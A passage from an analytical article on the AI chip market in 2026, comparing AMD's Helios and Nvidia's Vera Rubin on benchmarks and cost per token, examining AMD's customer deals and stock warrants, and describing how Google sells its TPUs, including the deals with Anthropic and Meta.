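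AMD entered no result for DeepSeek-R1 in the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference but said it intended to enter one in the future, according to Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Its most prominent entry in September was a system with 512 of its older MI355X GPUs, which Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, put in his headline. If AMD submits the MI455X to the next round, outsiders will be able to compare it with Vera Rubin under the same rules.

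By then Nvidia's figure may well have risen. It entered Vera Rubin as a preview, and its engineers usually make its chips faster through software after a launch. In April, 288 of its GB300 GPUs, the generation before Rubin, produced 2,494,310 tokens a second offline and 1,555,110 in a test with time limits, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. In September the same number of GB300s produced 8% more offline and 30% more with time limits, and a gain like the second for Vera Rubin would erase AMD's lead.

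AMD's engineers can improve their software too. AMD (2026) reported in June that the MI355X had become more than 100 times faster at running DeepSeek V4 in less than a month, as measured by SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark, InferenceX. The improvement was that large mainly because the model ran very badly on AMD's chips at first. A buyer who tests a new model on AMD hardware in the first week after its release may therefore get a misleadingly poor result.

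A chip's measured advantage can depend heavily on the test. In August Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* bases this on a SemiAnalysis workload that imitates AI agents, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. In MLPerf's offline scenario, Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is about 1.75 times per GPU. Both numbers can be correct, because Nvidia picked the most favorable point on a curve and measured output per megawatt instead of per GPU. But when results for the same machines can differ this much, a 30% advantage in one test doesn't show which chip will be faster at a customer's own work.

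AMD also claimed in July that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's rack. AMD's laboratory estimated both racks' output for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without running the machines, and used its own projection of hourly prices. The November figure is better evidence because AMD at least measured its own half of the comparison.

Few customers can check any of this themselves yet. Peddie reports that the server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios in early November, and The Next Web put mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Most of the "converts" that The Information described in mid-November must have been relying on AMD's figures or their experience with its older chips.

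### From speed to cost

Customers care about tokens per second mainly because they pay for GPUs by the hour. The conversion is simple:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{price per GPU-hour}}{3{,}600 \times \text{tokens per second}} \times 10^{6}.$$

The price is harder to estimate. A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026). That is about $73,000 per GPU, or $2.08 an hour if the owner runs it continuously for four years. Electricity, the building, interest, idle hours and the cloud company's profit add to that. The table assumes an illustrative $4 an hour for both makes, not a market price.

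| System and MLPerf scenario | Speed each user must get | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helios, offline (AMD's own test) | no requirement | 21,333 | 5.2 cents |
| Vera Rubin, offline | no requirement | 16,435 | 6.8 cents |
| Vera Rubin, server | first token within 2 seconds, then 12.5 a second | 16,332 | 6.8 cents |
| Vera Rubin, interactive | first token within 1.5 seconds, then 67 a second | 9,066 | 12.3 cents |

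At equal hourly prices, AMD's lead saves the customer about a cent and a half per million tokens. A company that produces a trillion tokens a day would save about $16,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year. The saving disappears if Helios costs 30% more per hour than Vera Rubin, or if the customer has to spend it on engineers to adapt its software to ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA.

Answer speed affects the cost per token more than AMD's lead does. Nvidia's cost per token nearly doubles from the server scenario to the interactive one, because the GPUs have to serve fewer users at once to answer each one faster. AMD's comparison covers only the offline scenario, so it doesn't show whether AMD would still be ahead for a company that sells fast answers, such as the maker of a coding assistant.

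Sharing each GPU among many users has the largest effect on the cost per token. A GPU that served one user at the ceiling of 1,260 tokens a second would cost 88 cents per million tokens, 17 times as much as in AMD's test. Idle capacity is expensive for neoclouds for the same reason. A GPU that is busy half the time produces tokens at twice the cost of one that is always busy, whichever company made it.

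The largest buyers effectively pay less than these prices because AMD also gives them stock warrants, which act as a rebate. OpenAI earns its warrants in stages, as it buys more chips and AMD's stock price rises, and Meta has a similar deal. SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD break the CUDA moat* calculates that with the full rebate, which requires a stock price of $600, their cost per token would be "practically negative". Their enthusiasm for Helios is therefore weak evidence that it would be a good purchase for a neocloud that pays cash.

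### Different chips for prefill and decode

When one GPU handles both prefill and decode, a long prompt that arrives while the GPU is writing answers can delay the next token for every user. Prefill also leaves much of the GPU's memory bandwidth unused, and decode leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused. Operators can avoid these problems by giving each stage its own group of GPUs and adjusting the size of the groups to demand. Nvidia offers free software for this, called Dynamo.

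The two groups can use different makes of chip. After prefill, the computer has to send the KV cache to the machine that will write the answer. For the 32,000-token prompt, the cache is about 2.2 gigabytes, which an MI455X could send over its network connection in under 8 milliseconds at full speed. Real transfers take longer, but a user would hardly notice the delay.

A customer could therefore buy a very different kind of chip for decode. The American company Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and puts static random-access memory (SRAM) on the chip itself. SRAM is much faster than the high-bandwidth memory beside a GPU but takes up far more space. One Cerebras CS-3 system has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which delivers 21,000 terabytes a second, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). That is 36 times the bandwidth of a GB300 rack, with less than 1/400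 of the memory. An operator would need eight CS-3s just to hold DeepSeek-R1 at four bits.

AMD and Cerebras announced a partnership in July 2026 that uses Helios for prefill and Cerebras's systems for decode. Julie Choi, the chief marketing officer of Cerebras, said the combination produces five times as many tokens per second per watt as existing systems. She also said Cerebras would install Helios racks in its own data centers before the end of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) reports both statements but gives no test conditions for the factor of five, so that figure is hard to evaluate.

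Nvidia had spent more to the same end, paying $20 billion for SRAM decode technology, according to *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026), which appeared when AMD's partnership became public. On 1 December, eight days after Huang's return, Nvidia also announced a multiyear collaboration with Cerebras. GB300 racks will do the prefill and CS-3 systems the decode, with Dynamo coordinating them. Cerebras expects to offer the combination in its own cloud this year and says installations in customers' data centers have begun. The companies plan to extend the design to Vera Rubin in 2027. Voltgrid News notes that they named no customers and published no speeds.

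Customers who want Cerebras's fast decode can now pair it with either AMD's or Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD's head start lasted about four months. The pairing is also awkward for AMD because it leaves Helios to process prompts, the stage in which memory bandwidth matters least. AMD claims a 15% lead per GPU in four-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia is ahead in the published figures for whole racks, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*. Helios would still have room for more KV caches while prompts are queued. But if operators move much of their decode to chips like Cerebras's, AMD will have to compete more on price and less on memory.

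## Which customers has AMD gained?

OpenAI, Oracle and Meta chose AMD's newest GPUs before anyone could test them. AMD (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, about a year before the first Helios racks began operating, and AMD (2026) announced a similar one with Meta in February 2026. Microsoft and Anthropic followed in July 2026, more than three months before the first reports about Huang.

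Chipmakers now measure their biggest contracts by the electrical power the equipment will draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose, for illustration, that a Helios rack and its cooling need 250 kilowatts. A gigawatt would then run 4,000 racks, which would hold 288,000 GPUs and cost about $21 billion at the rack price Mujtaba reported.

| Customer | Announced | AMD chips | Size | First delivery | How firm | Other suppliers |
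| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | MI450 series, then later generations | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Signed contract | Nvidia |
| Oracle | October 2025 | MI450 series | 50,000 GPUs at first | Third quarter of 2026 | Announced deployment | Nvidia |
| Meta | February 2026 | A custom MI450 GPU, then later generations | Up to 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Signed contract | Nvidia |
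| Microsoft | July 2026 | MI455X | Undisclosed | Second half of 2026 | Announced deployment | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | MI455X | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 for the first gigawatt | Announced partnership | Several, including Google |
| Cirrascale | July 2026 | MI455X and MI430X | Unknown | Unknown | Announced support | Offers a choice of hardware |

(The MI455X belongs to the MI450 series, so the different names mostly refer to the same generation.)

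### How firm are the large orders?

AMD calls its agreements with OpenAI and Meta "definitive", a legal term for a signed contract rather than a letter of intent. It doesn't use the word in its announcements about Microsoft and Anthropic. Even a definitive agreement doesn't necessarily oblige the customer to buy the full amount. Meta's is for "up to" 6 gigawatts, and both the OpenAI and Meta contracts include chips AMD hasn't released yet. The first gigawatt is the most certain part of each contract, because AMD has named the chip and the half-year in which deliveries start.

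AMD has begun some of those deliveries. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said on the 3 November earnings call that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle already had their first Helios racks running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Anthropic was ahead of schedule. But each Helios rack has only 72 GPUs, and mass production may not start until spring 2027.

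An analyst on the call asked whether customers would have the money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment planned for 2027. Su answered that AMD had planned the expansion with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to. She has an incentive to sound confident, but plans tied to specific data centers are better evidence of demand than a general statement of interest. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced up to 14 gigawatts between them. Even if they took all of the 2027 supply, most of that total would be due in 2028 or later.

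The Microsoft order is harder to judge because neither company has disclosed its size. Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, guessed that it was for hundreds of thousands of GPUs and worth between $5 billion and $10 billion. But at about $73,000 per GPU, $10 billion buys only 137,000, so Microsoft would have to spend more or get a steep discount to buy that many.

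Morgan also wrote in July that AMD and Nvidia had long since sold everything they could make for the rest of 2026, so a customer who lost faith in Nvidia in November could not have expected many AMD GPUs before 2027.

None of the four largest technology companies in the table has left Nvidia. OpenAI will fill its Ohio data center almost exclusively with Nvidia's equipment, and Meta expanded its work with Nvidia in October 2026. AMD announced Oracle's initial 50,000 GPUs in October 2025, the same month that Oracle (2025) unveiled a system that connects hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's GPUs. Oracle had already planned a cluster of up to 131,072 of AMD's older MI355X GPUs in June 2025.

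Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the AMD deal an important step "as we diversify our compute". Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that a range of hardware lets the company match each workload to a suitable machine. SiliconANGLE's *AMD's next reinvention* (2026) likewise described AMD as trying to become the "indispensable second platform" in a market that Nvidia would continue to dominate.

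### Cirrascale

Cirrascale, the San Diego cloud company in the opening of The Information's article, is closer to an ordinary buyer than OpenAI or Meta. It was an AMD customer long before Huang's troubles. In May 2025, Cirrascale (2025) announced that it would soon rent out the MI350 series. It already offered the previous GPU, the MI325X, and its vice president of marketing, Mike LaPan, told AMD that the addition met customers' desire for "flexibility and choice".

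On 14 July 2026 Cirrascale (2026) announced support for Helios, for customers who run or train very large models. It also added the MI430X, partly for "sovereign AI", which usually means systems that a country controls itself. LaPan (2026) gave the reasoning in *Cirrascale Brings AMD Helios and AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPUs*. He wrote that a company that commits to one vendor can expand more simply but has fewer options, while one that stays open can fit the hardware to each workload, "at the cost of more moving parts to manage". Cirrascale is paid to manage those parts, so it gains when its clients want more than one make of chip.

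Cirrascale therefore fits The Information's timeline, but "convert" overstates the change, because the company had been adding each generation of AMD's GPUs for well over a year. A cloud company can also announce support for a new rack before it has ordered many. By November 2026, more of Cirrascale's clients may have wanted AMD's hardware.

A small cloud like Cirrascale matters to AMD because it lets a company try its software on AMD's chips for a month for a few thousand dollars, without buying a rack. Cirrascale lists a server with eight MI300X GPUs, a model from 2023, at $22,499 a month, or as little as $17,999 with discounts. That is $3.08 to $3.85 per GPU-hour if the client uses it around the clock. A server with four of the older MI250s costs $4,679 a month or less, which is at most $1.60 per GPU-hour.

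### Other clouds and ordinary companies

TensorWave, another small cloud company, has gone further than Cirrascale and is building its service on AMD's GPUs. Its users include Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and Luma AI, which makes video-generation models. Wccftech calls TensorWave a $350 million customer of AMD. But TensorWave's chief executive, Darrick Horton, described the money as an investment that would let the company offer the MI355X to more clients, so not all of it will necessarily go to AMD. Horton, too, said that businesses want to grow without being "locked into a single ecosystem".

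Some companies rent AMD's GPUs instead of buying them. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, trains and runs its models on MI355Xs in Oracle's cloud, according to AMD. Oracle has rented out AMD's accelerators since 2024, so its cloud customers can move to AMD without changing providers.

Large companies outside the AI industry are harder to find among AMD's customers. The best example is the American telephone company AT&T, which trains models for telecommunications on the MI355X. AMD's *AT&T Case Study* adds that a whole model runs on a single GPU, so AT&T avoids the difficulties of splitting it across several. Like most of the evidence on smaller buyers, the case study is a supplier's success story, and it is weak evidence of how many other companies have chosen AMD.

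Su said in November that AMD had added dozens of first-time enterprise customers in finance, communications, retail and healthcare, but they were buying EPYC, its general-purpose server processors, which compete mainly with Intel's. Some of those customers may buy AI accelerators later. Su expected Dell, HPE and Lenovo to begin shipping Helios in the fourth quarter, which would at least let companies order it from their existing server suppliers.

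#### The export packages

AMD reportedly leads 11 of 33 AI export packages on a U.S. government list from November. Even if the count is right, the packages are not 11 customers. The Department of Commerce invited groups of American companies to assemble complete AI systems, which the government would offer to allies and partners as a "menu". Applicants did not have to name a foreign buyer, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

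The Department of Commerce gives the chosen groups priority access to federal financing, and American officials will promote their packages abroad. But the application period closed on 30 June, so the groups had picked AMD months before Nvidia's customers had any reason to worry about Huang.

### Is AMD paying for its customers?

OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if they meet certain conditions. A warrant has to vest, or become valid, before its holder can use it to buy shares. OpenAI's first portion vests when it deploys its first gigawatt, and the rest vests as its purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, and OpenAI has to reach the technical and commercial milestones needed for deployment on this scale.

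Meta's terms are slightly different. Its shares vest based on shipments and AMD's share price, but Meta can exercise the warrant only after meeting its own technical and commercial milestones, so it could have to wait to receive shares that have already vested.

Existing shareholders pay for this by owning a smaller part of AMD. If the company has $S$ shares and issues $W$ new ones, everyone else's stake shrinks by the fraction

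$$\frac{W}{S+W}.$$

AMD has about 1.66 billion shares, judging by the profit and earnings per share in 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese report on its results. Exercising one warrant in full would reduce an existing stake by about 9%. Exercising both would reduce it by about 16%, so a 1% stake would become about 0.84%.

Those shareholders come out ahead only if the deals raise AMD's total profit by more than about 19%, the increase needed to keep earnings per share level with 320 million more shares. At AMD's current rate of profit, that is about $1.9 billion a year, which looks small beside contracts for 12 gigawatts. The extra profit also has to continue after OpenAI and Meta have taken their last delivery, because the new shares are permanent.

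At the $600 share price required for the last portion, each warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for every gigawatt bought. That would be a discount of about three-quarters on the illustrative $21 billion cost of a gigawatt of Helios racks. At a lower share price, the customer gets fewer shares and each is worth less.

Critics can fairly say that AMD is paying for demand. AMD's defense is that the warrants depend on purchases, which answers part of the criticism well. A customer that signs a contract but never buys a gigawatt of chips gets no shares, so the sales that trigger the warrants will be real. But the condition doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta would have bought as much at the normal price, or anything at all.

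James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In return, AMD gets a stake in the company. It gets no stake in OpenAI or Meta, which instead receive AMD shares. Still, AMD is giving cash to a customer that is about to spend a lot on its chips, much as Nvidia does with neoclouds.

Microsoft's deal is better evidence that customers want the product itself. AMD mentioned neither a warrant nor an investment when it announced the deal, and Microsoft plans to use Helios to run leading models for its own services and its cloud customers. Microsoft may have negotiated an ordinary volume discount. Cloud providers such as Cirrascale have far less bargaining power and probably pay closer to the list price.

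The warrants can also reduce AMD's reported revenue, because American accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price cut. This effect was one of the main topics of the November earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD's reported sales to OpenAI and Meta may therefore look smaller than the number of GPUs would suggest.

### AMD's sales so far

AMD's data center business took in a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 97% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 66% Year-Over-Year Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth* (2026). This figure covers both server processors and AI accelerators, as TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) notes. Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises had each more than doubled. If so, the rest of the business, which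 is mostly AI GPUs, grew by less than 97%, and demand for ordinary processors contributed more to AMD's best quarter so far than the headlines about AI suggest.

In August, Morgan (2026) wrote in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* that AMD "might not be taking any bites" out of Nvidia's share of AI systems but was keeping up as the market expanded. The next quarter's results fit that judgment. Nvidia's total revenue rose 103% in its latest quarter, slightly faster than AMD's data center sales, and Nvidia's data center business was more than twelve times as large as AMD's.

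AMD forecasts faster growth than Nvidia. It expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, 27% more than in the third, as Helios and its new server processors reach more customers. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion implies growth of about 12% over a similar period. Nvidia would still add more revenue, about $14 billion compared with less than $4 billion for AMD.

AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, even though it is planning for a shrinking PC market, and Su said in August that its data center business would more than double. Nvidia forecasts growth of roughly 75% for its next fiscal year, which covers almost the same months. If both companies are right, AMD will start to take a little of Nvidia's share next year, and Morgan's judgment will be out of date. AMD made its forecast nine days before Huang resigned, so it was not counting on his departure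 to bring in customers.

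## How is Google selling its TPUs to other companies?

Google's TPU customers, like AMD's, made their largest commitments before Huang resigned. Anthropic has signed $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Moving from Nvidia to Google means switching to a different kind of chip, whereas AMD sells GPUs, as Nvidia does. Google also competes with several of the companies that want TPUs.

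### A grid of multipliers

An accelerator uses much more energy fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them, so a good design uses each fetched number in as many calculations as possible. Google's engineers did this by arranging thousands of multipliers in a square grid and wiring each one to its neighbors. Engineers call this a systolic array, after the pumping of the heart, because numbers move through it in regular beats.

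In the usual version, each cell of the grid holds one parameter of the model. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at every tick of the chip's clock. Running totals move downward. At each tick, a cell multiplies the input by its parameter, adds the total from the cell above, and passes both numbers on. Take this multiplication, with the inputs on the left and the parameters in the middle:

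$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the grid holds 5 and 6, and the bottom row holds 7 and 8. Inputs 1 and 3 enter the top row one after the other. Inputs 2 and 4 enter the bottom row one tick later, so each arrives with the right total from above. The results, in bold, leave at the bottom.

| Tick | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
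| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The grid does eight multiplications with eight numbers from memory. A processor that fetched both factors for each multiplication would need sixteen. To multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, the grid fetches $2n^2$ numbers instead of $2n^3$, so it uses each one $n$ times. Google's first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and each input took part in 256 multiplications on its way across.

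Half the cells in the table are idle because the grid has to fill up and empty again. With $m$ rows of input and $n \times n$ cells, the busy share is

$$\frac{m}{m+2n-2}.$$

A 256-by-256 grid reaches 0.2% utilization with a single row of data and 89% with 4,096 rows. Sending the next batch in right behind the first can raise utilization further. TPUs therefore suit work that comes in large, regular blocks, such as training, reading long prompts or serving many users at once.

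GPUs are better than TPUs for work that doesn't fit the grid. A matrix of 300 by 300 parameters needs four passes through a 256-by-256 grid and fills only 34% of the cells. Model designers who plan for TPUs from the start can avoid such sizes, but a GPU also has thousands of general-purpose cores, which handle unusual model designs, graphics and scientific simulation. When news of Google's talks with Meta broke in November 2025, Nvidia answered that its hardware was more versatile than chips designed for specific tasks, as Advisor Perspectives reported. That is true, but it matters less to a company that only wants to run language models. Google had just released Gemini 3, which was trained on TPUs and led most industry benchmarks that month.

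#### Thousands of TPUs as one machine

Google can connect up to 9,216 chips of its previous generation, Ironwood, into one machine called a pod. Each TPU links directly to six neighbors: left, right, front, back, above and below. The last chip in every row connects back to the first, a layout called a three-dimensional torus. Groups of 64 chips form cubes, and optical switches join the cubes by steering beams of light with tiny mirrors. If a cube fails, the operator can turn the mirrors to connect a spare.

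The torus makes it cheap to link thousands of chips, because most of the links need no switch. But data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. In a pod of 16 by 24 by 24 chips, the farthest two are 32 links apart. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, any GPU reaches any other through a single layer of switches. That helps with mixture-of-experts models but matters less for a huge training run, which can usually keep most of its traffic between neighboring chips.

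### From Google's own services to a product

Google first designed TPUs more than a decade ago for voice recognition and translation, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). It began renting them to cloud customers in 2018. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling TPUs to AI labs, financial firms and users of high-performance computing for use in their own buildings. The first deliveries followed the same quarter, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not name any customers but said the deliveries had brought in only a little revenue and that more would come in 2027.

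A customer can now get TPUs in three ways:

| | Google's cloud | Another company's cloud | The customer's data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the TPUs | Google | The other cloud company | The customer, or investors who lease them to it |
| Who pays for them at first | Google | The cloud company and its lenders | The customer, or the investors and their lenders |
| Who runs them | Google | The cloud company, with Google's software and support | The customer or its contractor |
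| Example | Meta's rental agreement | Crux AI, and Oracle from 2027 | Anthropic's leases through Broadcom |

(The "customer's data center" is often a building that the customer rents.)

Renting from Google requires the least commitment, since the customer doesn't have to buy a machine or find electricity for it. But Google has to spend heavily before it earns anything. Alphabet expects $195 billion to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its shares fell more than 10% after hours in October when investors saw the spending and the negative free cash flow, Parekh reports. Selling through others lets Google place more TPUs without paying for every building.

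Crux AI is a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone, which put in an initial $5 billion of equity. Crux owns and runs the data centers, Google supplies TPUs, software and services, and the two expect to have 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Crux has a $22 billion loan for chips and has asked its banks to raise it to $29 billion. If they agree, Crux will be able to borrow nearly six dollars for each dollar of Blackstone's equity, an arrangement that works only if it finds tenants whom banks trust.

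Oracle announced on 27 October that it would rent out TPUs from 2027, becoming the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. Oracle will supply the power, cooling and data center networking, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The companies did not disclose capacity or financial terms, but The Information reported that Oracle was buying the chips. Oracle's customers will be able to choose TPUs as well as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs.

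*Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google sells a complete system with networking and software. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors on 28 October that a buyer gets "much more than just a chip", and counted more than 100 "significant" TPU customers. Twelve days later Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, put the total at "nearly 100", including trading firms, retailers and universities. Most of them presumably rent, because Kurian said these customers start in Google's cloud, and in the second quarter Alphabet had only a limited number of contracts to supply TPU systems to other sites.

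### Anthropic, Meta and the others

| Customer | Made public | Size | How it gets the TPUs | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | From Google | Announced, and since expanded |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts | Through Broadcom | Signed, to start in 2027 |
| Meta | February 2026 | Billions of dollars over several years | Google's cloud | Reportedly signed |
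| OpenAI | October 2026 | Unknown | Purchase | Reported plan |
| Oracle | October 2026 | Undisclosed | For its own cloud | Announced, to start in 2027 |
| Meta | December 2026 | About 375 megawatts, tens of billions of dollars | Crux AI | Under negotiation |
| Meta | December 2026 | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Google's cloud | Under negotiation |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) called the April agreement its "most significant compute commitment to date". The American chip company Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, will provide the capacity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026). Broadcom told investors that the amount of capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success, as Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* notes.

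Parekh estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic has tied about $400 billion to TPUs, roughly half of all its computing commitments. About 40% of that, the $161.2 billion of leases through Broadcom, is both signed and definitely for TPUs. Another $114.5 billion goes to Google Cloud, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of it is for TPUs. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is only Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend between 2028 and 2031. The Broadcom leases alone make Anthropic by far the largest known outside customer for TPUs.

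In early November, Anthropic amended its prospectus and put its commitment to Google at at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Google delivers it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That commitment is much firmer than the "up to" amounts in AMD's contracts. Anthropic also committed $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

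Anthropic buys little equipment itself. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the machines and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

In June, for example, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company created to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Broadcom would protect the lenders holding the safest debt if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

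Anthropic can also put off paying some of the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent, with interest that accumulates instead of falling due in cash. At 9% compounded once a year, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years grows to

$$1 \times 1.09^5 \approx 1.54 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

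Google is one of Anthropic's funders, and can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Critics of Nvidia's circular financing could object to this arrangement for much the same reasons.

#### Meta

The talks that The Information reported in November 2025 led to at least one contract. In February 2026 Meta agreed to rent TPUs through Google Cloud to train and run its next language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026), which relays another article by The Information. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, dates a very similar deal, probably the same one, to April. Days before the February report, Meta had announced plans to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

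It is less clear whether Meta has carried out the other half of the plan, installing TPUs in its own buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta, and its headline puts them in Meta's own data centers. But Meta could also be serving those models on rented TPUs, and in February it was still only considering buying TPUs for 2027.

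Meta is now close to two more deals, one with Crux and one with Google Cloud. On 2 December Bloomberg reported that Meta was negotiating to lease about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux, three-quarters of the capacity the venture plans to rent out next year. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says the terms of both deals could still change.

These are the only large TPU deals in the table that came to light after Huang resigned, and neither is signed. Faisal attributes them to delays in building data centers across the United States, which make renting faster than building. He mentions Huang's brief removal only because it hurt the share prices of neoclouds. Meta had already been renting TPUs for months by then, so the December talks look like a continuation of its year-old plan.

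#### OpenAI

The Information reported in late October that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. OpenAI had rented some in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them. This time it has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its best models to TPUs, for both training and inference. Parekh calls this "a team" and no longer a test drive. The advertisement is decent evidence of serious interest, but not of how many chips OpenAI will buy.

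Even a large TPU purchase would leave OpenAI heavily committed to Nvidia. Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had promised to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. The terms of Nvidia's guarantee almost entirely exclude TPUs from the Ohio data center, so OpenAI would have to put them elsewhere.

### New chips and lease guarantees

Google introduced two TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. On 9 November, three days before Huang resigned, it added two more based on those chips, the 8tx and the 8i Max. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but keeps data and models sealed off while processing them. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for models that have to keep very long texts in memory. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* that Google gave no price or release date for either.

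The additions show how much outside customers now influence Google's plans. Vahdat wrote that businesses had asked for more room for long contexts, and that some highly regulated customers wanted special encryption. Designing a new chip takes years, but Google can rearrange existing chips into a new system much faster. LeMagIT judged in *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) that both systems were meant more for private data centers than for the cloud. For example, a bank that won't send its data to Google might accept an 8tx in its own building.

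Google also helps its customers' landlords get loans. By July 2026 it had promised to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centers it doesn't own if the tenants stop paying, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these guarantees as the way Google competes with Nvidia to sell chips. They work like Nvidia's backstops for neoclouds.

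The amount is slightly larger than the $39.5 billion of lease guarantees and rent-back agreements that Nvidia had given AI clouds by the same month. If a neocloud feared in mid-November that Huang's successor would be less generous, Google was an obvious alternative because it could offer both guarantees and chips. This is probably the most plausible way for the resignation to have helped Google. But Google had built up its guarantees months earlier, and no neocloud has said that it switched during the eleven days for this reason.

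### Is a TPU cheaper than a GB300?

Anthropic and Meta do not publish what they pay per TPU, so comparisons with Nvidia depend on estimates. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that a large customer could rent Google's Ironwood TPU for up to 41% less per chip-hour than Nvidia's GB300. It assumed a contract as large as Anthropic's and included a profit for Google. A company that wants a few dozen chips would probably not get that price.

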